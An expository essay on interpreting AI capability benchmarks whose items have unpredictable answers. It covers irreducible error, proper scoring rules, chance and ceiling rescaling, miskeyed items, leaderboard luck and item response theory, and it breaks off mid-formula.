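# Interpreting capability evaluations whose answers are statistically unpredictable

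## What makes a test answer unpredictable

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks that evaluators give to many systems and score in the same way. Each item in a benchmark is one question or task, together with the answer or automatic test used to grade it. Readers usually take a higher share of correct items to mean a more capable system, which assumes that a good enough solver could get every item right. This assumption fails for some items because the outcome is partly random, the solver lacks a fact it needs, or the official answer is wrong.

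Suppose a benchmark has three items. The first is 38 + 47, and the answer key lists 85. The second is to predict the next roll of a fair die. The third is 26 + 58, for which the key wrongly lists 74 because its writer forgot to carry the ten.

A system that misses 38 + 47 has made a mistake that a better method of adding would fix. Missing the die roll is no evidence about a system's ability, since any guess has a five in six chance of being wrong. The answer key for 26 + 58 is wrong, so a system that correctly answers 84 loses the point. A system that gains the point has either made the same mistake as the key's writer or seen the key, so failing this item is, if anything, weak evidence that the system can add.

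The chance level is the expected score of guessing without relevant knowledge. The ceiling is the best expected score that an honest solver, meaning one that has not obtained the answers, could reach. For 38 + 47, the chance level is close to zero and the ceiling is one, so skill can make almost the whole difference between a score of zero and a score of one. For the die, both figures are one in six. For the miskeyed sum, the ceiling is practically zero. If the miskeyed sum offered four options, a solver picking at random would match the key a quarter of the time and so outscore a solver that added correctly, which would never match it.

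### Irreducible error and learning error

Statisticians divide a solver's error into the part that skill can remove and the part that it cannot. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) apply this division to a problem in sociology, where researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age nine.

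Take all the children whose survey answers agree on every question. Lundberg and colleagues call such children observationally identical. A prediction method has no means of telling them apart, so it must give them all the same number, and the number with the smallest expected squared error is the group's average grade. Predicting one child's grade is therefore the same task as estimating a group average, and a prediction can miss for two separate reasons. The child may be far from the average of the group, or the method may have estimated that average badly. In symbols, with X for the information supplied, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction:

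E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The left side is the expected squared error of the prediction. The term E[V(Y | X)] is the variance of the outcome within each group of cases that look identical, averaged over all cases. This is the irreducible error, which remains even if a predictor makes the best possible use of the information in the task. It does not depend on the prediction f(X). The other term is the learning error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the true group average. A better method, more training data or more computation could remove it. There is no cross term because deviations from the group average cancel out within each group.

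If the question is whether the die's next roll will be a six, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the average outcome is 1/6 and the variance is 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.139. A forecaster who knows nothing about dice and says one half adds a learning error of (1/2 − 1/6)², or about 0.111, for a total expected squared error of exactly 0.25. Teaching this forecaster about dice can reduce the total to about 0.139 at best.

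Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divide learning error into two parts. One comes from choosing a poor type of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. The other comes from a poor fit within the chosen type, caused by too little data. More data of the same kind fixes only the poor fit.

Irreducible error is a property of the task as posed. Lundberg and colleagues state that no new learning procedure can lower it and that only a change to the task can. Supplying more information is one such change, and Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* how much it helps. If Z is a fact the task leaves out, the variance of Y given X alone equals the average variance that would remain if Z were also known, plus the variance, across values of Z, of the mean of Y given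 X and Z. This second term is the average reduction in variance from learning Z.

Suppose someone looks at the die and tells the forecaster only whether the number is even or odd. The chance of a six becomes 1/3 after "even" and zero after "odd", and the variance falls on average from 5/36 to 4/36. But after "even" it rises to 2/9, so the forecaster knows more and is less sure about the six. Gruber and colleagues prove that such cases can arise whenever a task omits a relevant variable, so one overall figure for irreducible error can understate the uncertainty of particular items.

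Adding information to a prediction task lowers the irreducible error but tends to raise the learning error, so the total error can rise or fall until there is enough data. Lundberg and colleagues point out that 12,942 survey questions, even with only two possible answers each, would allow 2 to the power 12,942 different sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Hardly any group of children with the same answers would be large enough for a method to estimate its average directly.

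### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers have an older pair of terms for much the same distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means "head". No such reference exists for the coin toss.

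Whether an answer counts as unpredictable depends on what the solver may consult, and the examples are clear because everyone agrees on that. Gruber and colleagues observe that a die roll is pure chance to someone who measures nothing and fully determined for someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) build this dependence into their definition, which they wrote for engineers who assess risk and reliability. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification methods, makes the same point as practical advice, noting that measuring additional features can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty.

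The irreducible error of a test question depends on the date and on the tools that the evaluator allows, even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a question asks for the winner of a particular election. Before the vote, the best answer is a probability. After the vote, a system with web access can look the winner up. For a system without web access whose training data end before polling day, the best answer is still a probability, even though millions of people know the result.

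Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are no longer useful. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, argues that the two words cover too many different concepts. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness of the data that train a model, for the randomness of the data that test it, and for the uncertainty that would remain in its predictions after unlimited further training data. These quantities can all differ, because a model's probabilities need not match those of the real world. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a measure of risk that includes a comparison with outside data.

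The complaint matters for reading test results because a system's 50 per cent confidence in an answer describes the system, and the item may still be as easy as looking up *kichwa*. The terms "irreducible error" and "learning error" avoid much of the confusion because they refer to a stated task and a stated measure of error, but the split between them is still hard to observe. Outside toy cases such as the die, nobody knows the true group averages, and Gruber and colleagues cite a standard textbook for the point that analysts generally cannot compute the components from real data.

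### Five causes

The simplest cause of an unpredictable answer is a random outcome. For example, a solver without instruments can't predict a die roll or the next draw of a fair lottery better than chance.

Future events can be just as hard to predict without being random in any deep sense. One girl in the grades study, whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella, had a settled childhood up to the last survey at age nine. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork suffered. No question asked at age nine could have recorded this. Unforeseeable events like these can affect any item that asks a system for a forecast, and they are more likely when the gap between question and outcome is longer.

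An answer can also be unpredictable because information was withheld or badly measured. In these cases the relevant fact already exists, and someone could have supplied it. Gruber and colleagues mention black-and-white images, which lack colour information that a classifier might need. An item that shows such a photograph and asks for the colour of a car is hard for this reason alone. Coarse measurement also loses information. A survey that offers four answers to a question about closeness to one's mother records a cool relationship and a violent one as the same answer, and no method can separate them afterwards.

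Ambiguity arises when competent people read the question or the evidence differently. Gruber and colleagues give the example of medical images on which experts reach different diagnoses. Dataset builders often keep only the majority verdict, which loses how divided the experts were. If six of ten specialists see disease and four do not, the answer key lists "disease", and a solver who agrees with the four is marked wrong. The remedy is partly to rewrite the question and partly to keep all ten verdicts and grade the solver against their distribution.

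The last cause is label errors, which are items whose official answer or automatic test is wrong, like the key to 26 + 58. Gruber and colleagues show that careless errors in a key generally do not cancel out over many items. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" for 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no items, and that the key-writer flips one answer in ten at random. The flips turn 9 per cent of the set from "yes" to "no" and only 1 per cent from "no" to "yes", so the key has "yes" for 82 per cent. The bias disappears only when the true answers split evenly. Collecting more items with the same flaw makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

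The five causes overlap in practice, and they call for different responses. Evaluators can correct an answer key, reword a question or supply a missing measurement, but for a random outcome or a future event it makes more sense to change what counts as a good answer. The list excludes questions whose answers can be derived only through an enormous calculation, because their irreducible error is zero by definition, even if they seem impossible for current solvers.

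### Scoring a probability

When no solver can reliably predict the outcome, an evaluator can ask for a probability and grade that. Brier (1950), working at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the best-known method in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that a badly chosen scoring system could lead forecasters to predict something other than what they expect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no question with forecast p and outcome o, a single forecast contributes (p − o)². Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", or for every category if there are more, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure on a yes-or-no question. Published scores are comparable only when they use the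 same convention.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, although machine-learning researchers usually reverse the sign and call the result a loss. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty.

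Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and as strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper because, if the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest only when p equals q. This is the decomposition from above, with irreducible error q(1 − q) and learning error (p − q)².

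The table applies both rules to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. All figures are losses, so lower is better. The logarithmic column uses natural logarithms.

| Forecast for "six" | Brier, if a six comes | Brier, if no six comes | Expected Brier | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 1/6 | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
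| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.833 | infinite |

A forecast of 1/6 has the lowest expected loss under either rule, but on every roll a more extreme forecast gets a perfect score: 1 if a six comes up, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) explains that when developers train a language model by rewarding its forecasts, a single training step may reward a reckless prediction most and penalise the correct one, and a forecast of 1/6 never receives the maximum reward. The advantage of the correct forecast shows only over many rolls.

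Ordinary right-or-wrong grading hides that advantage. Gneiting and Raftery treat accuracy as a scoring rule that gives a point when the outcome the forecaster considered most likely happens, and they show that this rule is proper but not strictly proper. On the question about the six, forecasts of 0, 1/6 and 0.4 all amount to "no", and all are right five times in six. A benchmark that records only the final answer therefore can't be used to distinguish a solver that knows the odds from one whose forecast is only on the correct side of one half.

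Even a strictly proper score depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. The best possible Brier score is 0.139 on die rolls and 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, so a perfect forecaster of coin tosses scores worse than a mediocre forecaster of die rolls. Gneiting and Raftery warn of this in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are much easier to predict than others, and they treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

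## How unpredictable items change a benchmark score

Suppose that every item in a benchmark is a multiple-choice question with four options, and that nobody can predict the answers to 20 per cent of them. On those items every solver can only guess, while the answers to the other 80 per cent are within reach of skill. Write u for the share of items that allow only guessing, g for the chance level on them, and a for the share of the remaining items that a solver gets right. The expected score is a mixture of the two parts:

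S = ug + (1 − u)a

With u = 0.2 and g = 0.25, guessing adds 5 percentage points to every solver's expected score. The maximum expected score is 5 + 80 = 85 per cent, for a solver that gets all the other items right. A solver with a = 0.90 has an expected score of 77 per cent and one with a = 0.95 has 81 per cent, so a 5-point difference in ability produces a 4-point difference in score.

Error rates are more misleading than scores. The better of these two solvers makes half as many avoidable mistakes as the other, but its total error rate is only about a sixth lower (19 per cent against 23).

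Guessing also adds noise. If 100 of the benchmark's 500 items allow only guessing, a solver can expect to get 25 of those right, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 items, or 0.9 percentage points of the total score. The unpredictable items therefore shrink the gap between two systems' scores and make the measured gap less reliable.

### Rescaling the score

Evaluators can correct for the compressed scale by measuring how far a system has come from the chance level to the ceiling:

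rescaled score = (S − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level)

A guesser expects 0 and a solver at the ceiling expects 1. When every item has four options, the chance level for the whole benchmark is also g, and the mixture model gives

S − g = (1 − u)(a − g)

ceiling − g = (1 − u)(1 − g)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels 1 − u and leaves (a − g)/(1 − g). The rescaled score therefore depends only on how well the solver does on the predictable items, no matter how many unpredictable items the benchmark contains. The two solvers above have rescaled scores of 0.87 and 0.93.

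The cancellation works only if the evaluator uses the true ceiling, and many evaluators assume 100 per cent. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains the method of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. A raw score of 60 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 46.67 per cent. *NeuralBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret brain recordings, also puts a perfect score at the top of its scale, though it notes that noise in the recordings makes that score unattainable.

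The table shows what happens in the running example, where the true ceiling is 85 per cent, if an evaluator assumes something else.

| Raw score | Rescaled, ceiling 82% | Rescaled, ceiling 85% (true) | Rescaled, ceiling 88% | Rescaled, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| 77% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 69% |
| 81% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 75% |

A 3-point error in the ceiling changes the weakest system's rescaled score by about 1 point and the strongest system's by 4 or 5. The effect on the remaining room for improvement is more serious. At a raw score of 81 per cent, a system would appear to have 2 per cent of the range left to gain under one assumed ceiling and 11 per cent under another. Such errors can easily arise because evaluators usually have to estimate the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) studied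 four common estimators in neuroscience and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings, which would make rescaled scores too high.

The assumed chance level can also be wrong. The forum user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that the Open LLM Leaderboard assumed ten options for every question in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. About 17 per cent of the questions have only three to nine options, so guessing scores slightly higher than the leaderboard assumed.

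Evaluators also differ over scores below chance. Hugging Face sets them to zero, while *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, keeps them. With K options, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/(K − 1), so guessing averages zero. Setting negative results to zero removes a guesser's unlucky results but keeps the lucky ones, so the guesser's average over several subtasks is above zero. It also hides below-chance scores from capable systems, which may be a sign of a faulty answer key.

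### Items with a wrong key

Items that allow only guessing give all solvers the same expected score, but items with a wrong key, like 26 + 58, give more capable solvers a lower one. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. Where the key is right, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Where the key is wrong, it gets the point only if it doesn't know the answer and happens to pick the option the key lists, so it scores (1 − k)/4 on average. This falls further below the chance level of 25 per cent as k rises.

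Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items. For each item they fitted a curve for the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(s(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is b, and s is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Very weak models match the answer key with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. A hard but sound item has a high b and a d near 1. If every model can only guess, c and d are equal and the curve is flat. If the key is wrong, d can be lower than c, and the curve slopes downwards.

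Land and Bikel flagged the items whose results fitted a falling curve better than a rising one. They then examined reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On flagged items from benchmarks of such judgements, most with two options, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key 78 per cent of the time and its peers 38 per cent. The peers' figure is low partly because the method flags items on which strong models' answers tend to differ from the key, but this does not explain Skywork's high figure. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they cannot tell which from the answers alone.

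A falling curve does not prove that the answer key is wrong. The method flagged 6 of 165 GPQA items, though Land and Bikel treated them as correctly keyed because experts had written and checked them. On the flagged items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option.

Stronger systems don't always do worse on items with wrong answer keys. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. This is probably because the training labels contained the same mistakes. An honest solver can't predict accidental errors in a key, but a system can learn consistent ones, and its wrong answers then raise its score.

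The effect on rankings varies. In the ten test sets of that 2021 study, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, yet correcting them left the order of the models unchanged. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5 per cent are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before revision and second from the top afterwards. This can happen when most systems solve nearly all the sound items, because much of the order then depends on the faulty ones.

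### Scores that stop rising

A score that levels off just below the ceiling is weak evidence about whether the systems are still improving. In the running example, a solver that goes from 98 to 100 per cent on the predictable items gains 1.6 points. If it then learns to solve much harder problems, its score stays the same, because the benchmark contains no such problems. Systems that had stopped improving would produce the same flat line, so anyone who extrapolates the line needs to know where the ceiling is.

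The errors that top-scoring models still make are also poor evidence of weakness. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult images. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 per cent of the errors fell on images that either a set of corrected labels or two judges flagged as mislabelled. Almost half of these models' apparent errors may therefore have been faults in the answer key. Combining benchmarks does not remove the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on one capability scale, acknowledges that its estimates inherit the benchmarks' limitations, including ceilings on the achievable score.

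### The luck of the leader

When many systems are about equally good, the top-ranked one ranks first partly because of luck. Suppose that ten systems all get 380 of the 400 predictable items right and guess independently on the other 100, with a one-in-four chance of getting each right. Each system's expected score is 81 per cent. But the luckiest of the ten will, on average, guess about 32 items correctly instead of 25, and score about 82.3 per cent. A reader who took the mixture model at face value would overestimate that system's accuracy on the predictable items by about 1.7 percentage points.

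*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) gives an exact formula for the expected best score among t independent guessers who guess on every item. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k)^t, so the probability that the best of them gets exactly k right is F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. The expected best score is the average of k, weighted by these probabilities, divided by n. On 100 two-option items, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5 per cent. On 1,000 items, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach that average.

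The same arithmetic applies when a researcher tries many prompts on one model and reports the best result. Yauney and Mimno ran 288 such experiments with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of them, but in 56 of those 255 it did no better than the expected best score among the same number of random guessers.

Luck also matters on tasks that nobody could pass by guessing, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks and may happen to suit one system. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, re-ranked all 173 entries on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling this excess down to match 500 tasks, they concluded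 that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark could not reliably rank the entries within a leading group of 13. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half many times, chose the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's original score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. The correction treats each system's recorded answers as fixed, so variation between repeated runs of the same system needs a separate check. Halving the leader's expected advantage takes about four times as many tasks, but adding more tasks of the same kind would not raise the ceiling.

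### Grading probabilities instead of answers

As with the forecasts for the die, a forecaster who gives an event a 51 per cent chance has the same accuracy as one who gives it a 90 per cent chance. If such events happen nine times in ten, their expected Brier scores are 0.242 and 0.09 respectively, where lower is better. If the events happen only 51 per cent of the time, the forecaster who said 51 per cent has the better expected score, 0.25 against 0.40.

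A proper scoring rule can distinguish between solvers even on items where all of them are guessing. On a four-option item that nobody can answer, a solver that gives each option 25 per cent has a loss of 0.75 under Brier's original formula, while one that puts all its confidence in a single option has an expected loss of 1.5. Both have the same expected accuracy, so only their probabilities can show which one is overconfident.

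Ordinary multiple-choice tests discard similar information. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modelled how strongly 189 language models favoured each option, including the wrong ones, on 31,554 items. Its method predicted held-out results more accurately than methods that record only right or wrong.

### Scores as inferences

All these corrections rest on assumptions about what a score measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability requires a theory of capability, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. They find that most evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, in which a score is the sum of a true score and an error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Capability then means average performance on items of this kind. By that definition, a perfect solver in the running example has a capability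 of 85 per cent. To claim instead that the solver has nothing left to learn, an evaluator needs a theory of which items depend on ability.

One candidate model that Jo and Wilson describe gives each item a slip probability, the chance that a solver with the necessary skills fails, and a guess probability, the chance that a solver without them succeeds. These two probabilities can also describe unpredictable items. If an item asks for the result of a die roll, skilled and unskilled solvers succeed equally often. If an item's answer key is wrong, skilled solvers can succeed less often than unskilled ones, so the error is related to ability.

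The mixture model also assumes that u and g are the same for every solver. This fails if one system can search the web for an answer that another has to guess. Jo and Wilson stress that AI systems' errors often depend on the wording or format of a question. A system that gets an item right in one phrasing and wrong in another may appear to be guessing, even though a better system could answer the item reliably.

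Jo and Wilson discuss two views held by researchers who see less need for a theory. One is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need only be simple and roughly track progress. The other is that benchmarks matter for how well their scores predict results in real use. Guessable items are a minor problem for the first view because they compress the scores but leave their expected order intact. Wrong answer keys are a greater problem because they can reverse the order. Truong and colleagues prove that if the total score captures everything a test shows about ability, success on every item must correlate positively with the total. A wrongly keyed item can violate this condition, which a team relies on when it ranks systems by total score alone.

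Predicting performance in a new setting also requires knowing the share of unpredictable cases there. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that using a score as a predictor requires evidence from the setting that the claim is about, which evidence that the score measures capability does not supply. A solver with a = 0.95 would succeed 95 per cent of the time in a job with no unpredictable cases, but only 60 per cent of the time if half the cases allowed only a one-in-four guess.

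## Telling learnable signal from chance

The mixture model assumes that the evaluator knows which items allow only guessing. In practice, evaluators usually have to infer this from systems' answers. They can check whether a total score is better than chance, whether a gap between two systems would remain if the test were repeated, and whether more capable systems do better on a given item.

### Testing a score against guessing

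A guesser on 100 four-option items, as in the running example, averages 25 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of getting at least m items right is

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k), summed over k from m to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 100. A guesser gets 32 or more right 6.9 per cent of the time, and 33 or more 4.5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of mistaking a guesser for a solver must therefore require 33 correct answers.

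That threshold is too low for an evaluator who tests many systems. If twenty systems all guess, the chance that at least one reaches 33 is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^20, or about 60 per cent. To bring this risk below 5 per cent, the evaluator must require 39 correct answers, because a threshold of 38 still leaves a risk of 5.4 per cent.

The stricter threshold makes it easier to miss real ability. A system that can answer a few items without guessing, and has an expected score of 30, reaches the single-system threshold of 33 only 29 per cent of the time and the stricter threshold of 39 only 3 per cent of the time. Failing the test on 100 items is therefore weak evidence that a system can only guess. On 1,000 items, a system with the same accuracy would pass the single-system test about 97 per cent of the time.

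The test also depends on using the right chance level. If the answer key lists option C for 33 of the 100 items, a system that always picks C will pass without any relevant capability. A pass also applies only to the total score. A system that scores 80 is clearly not guessing on every item, but some of the items may still be pure chance.

### Varying answers and the choice of items

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this source of luck from the luck of which items the benchmark contains. Let A be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, x the item, and ε the random numbers behind a particular run. Then

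Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

The first term is the data variance, which measures how much the system's expected success differs from item to item. The second is the prediction variance, which measures how much its answers to the same item vary. If a benchmark has N items and the system answers each of them K times, the variance of its average score is

[Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]) / K] / N

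Repeated runs use the same items, so they reduce only the prediction variance. Reducing the variance that comes from the choice of items requires more items.

On 100 four-option items that nobody can predict, a solver that makes a fresh random choice on every run has a 25 per cent chance of getting each item right. All of its variance is prediction variance, and its average over many runs settles at 25 per cent. Another solver makes one random choice per item and repeats it on every run. Its score has the same standard deviation as a single run of the first solver, 4.3 percentage points, but a thousand runs would reproduce the same lucky and unlucky choices. Making a system more consistent can therefore stabilise its score across runs without reducing the effect of luck on that score. Wang measured this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction variance was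 larger than data variance at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers vary more, and smaller at a low temperature, while the total was about the same.

In another of Wang's examples, one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Both would give the same answers every time, so there is no prediction variance. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, either count would typically move by about 5, so the gap of 2 is no evidence that one system is better. The choice of questions matters unless the goal is to answer those particular questions, as in a driving test with published questions.

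### Comparing two systems item by item

If two systems answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract their results on each item before averaging. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Items that are easy or hard for both then cancel out, so the comparison can detect a smaller gap.

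Suppose system A gets 410 of 500 items right and system B gets 390. If we treat these as results from two separate exams, the scores differ by 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5 points, and luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Now suppose the item-by-item results show that the systems differ on only 60 items, of which A wins 40 and B wins 20. The sign test measures how often a fair coin would give a split at least this lopsided. Dividing the difference in wins by the square root of the total number of wins gives 20/√60, or about 2.6 standard errors, which luck would produce only about one time in a hundred.

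Items on which systems can only guess weaken this comparison. Two systems that guess independently on a four-option item get different results 37.5 per cent of the time, so 100 such items would add about 37 meaningless wins and losses. Averaging over repeated runs removes most of these, which is why pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two typical systems scoring near 50 per cent must differ by about 12 points before an ordinary comparison can detect the gap. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

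Wang also reanalysed a published training experiment in which two versions of a model started from the same point and were trained on software tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. A paired analysis found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

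Many published results do not include answers to individual items. For these, Wang suggests estimating the standard error of a paired difference from a single system's score, as √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the system's accuracy and N is the number of items. The two errors were close across the benchmarks he studied. For a system that scores 50 per cent on 500 items, the estimate is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points could easily be luck. The rule understates the standard error on multiple-choice tests when both systems score near chance, because lucky guesses are less likely to fall on the same items than answers the systems know.

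A difference that passes these tests may still be unimportant. Suppose one system has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61 per cent chance. With enough runs, an evaluator can be sure that the second is better. But if each system answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100 per cent.

Inconsistent answers also don't prove that an item is unpredictable. To find out, an evaluator needs results from other systems.

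### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to estimate the ability of people and the properties of exam questions at the same time. Its two-parameter logistic model is the curve that Land and Bikel fitted, with the lower limit c fixed at 0 and the upper limit d at 1:

P = σ(s(θ − b))

A solver whose ability θ equals the difficulty b succeeds half the time. If the discrimination s is 2, a solver one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time and one a unit below succeeds 12 per cent. If s is 0.2, the same two solvers succeed 55 and 45 per cent of the time, so the result does little to distinguish them.

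Evaluators cannot observe ability, difficulty or discrimination directly. They collect a table of right and wrong answers from many systems and search for the values that make the whole table most probable. The usual method treats a system's answers to different items as independent once its ability is fixed.

Anyone can sometimes guess a multiple-choice item correctly, so the three-parameter model lets the curve start at a value c above 0. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) treats c as covering any success that does not depend on knowledge. The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord published in 1981, also lets the curve's upper limit, d, fall below 1. This can describe an item that even the best solvers sometimes miss because its outcome is partly random.

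The table gives the success rates for five kinds of four-option item, all with s = 2 and c = 0.25. The first three columns represent existing systems, and the last represents a far more capable system that nobody has built.

| Item | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item (b = 0, d = 1) | 26% | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Partly random outcome (b = 0, d = 0.7) | 26% | 48% | 69% | 70% |
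| Only guessing possible (d = 0.25) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong key (b = 0, d = 0.02) | 25% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Sound but very hard (b = 6, d = 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 99% |

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that a language model's fitted lower limit may reflect memorised answers, a preference for certain options or the wording of the prompt rather than random guessing. An upper limit is hard to estimate unless some tested systems are far more able than the item requires. The extra parameters do not reliably improve the fit. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared versions with one to four parameters and found no consistent pattern in their performance. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, adding the lower limit consistently helped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but gave mixed results on the other benchmarks.

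### Items with flat or falling curves

A simpler measure of discrimination needs no fitted curve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) correlates success on each item with the systems' total scores on all the other items. It treats a correlation near zero or below as a sign of a possible problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, one item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, and some systems that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items.

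An item may be flagged because its outcome is random, because its answer key is wrong, or because it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark hardly covers, like one chemistry question in a history exam. Truong and colleagues list this last case among the known weaknesses of the method. They also point out that the highest possible correlation falls when nearly all systems pass an item or nearly all fail it, so very easy and very hard items can look worse than they are.

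With few systems, many items are also flagged by chance. If an item's true correlation with the other items is 0.3, a sample of 20 systems will show a negative correlation about one time in ten. With 100 independent systems this would almost never happen, but language models often share training data and methods, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent solvers. Wang adds that evaluators should reduce the prediction variance before attributing low correlations to the items. If each system has answered only once, a low correlation may be due to the systems' inconsistency.

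Hofmann and Heineman's team showed that discrimination can still be useful without a verdict on each item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six further models at many stages of training and chose each model's next item according to its answers so far. The method picks the item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down the estimate of ability:

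I = s² × P × (1 − P)

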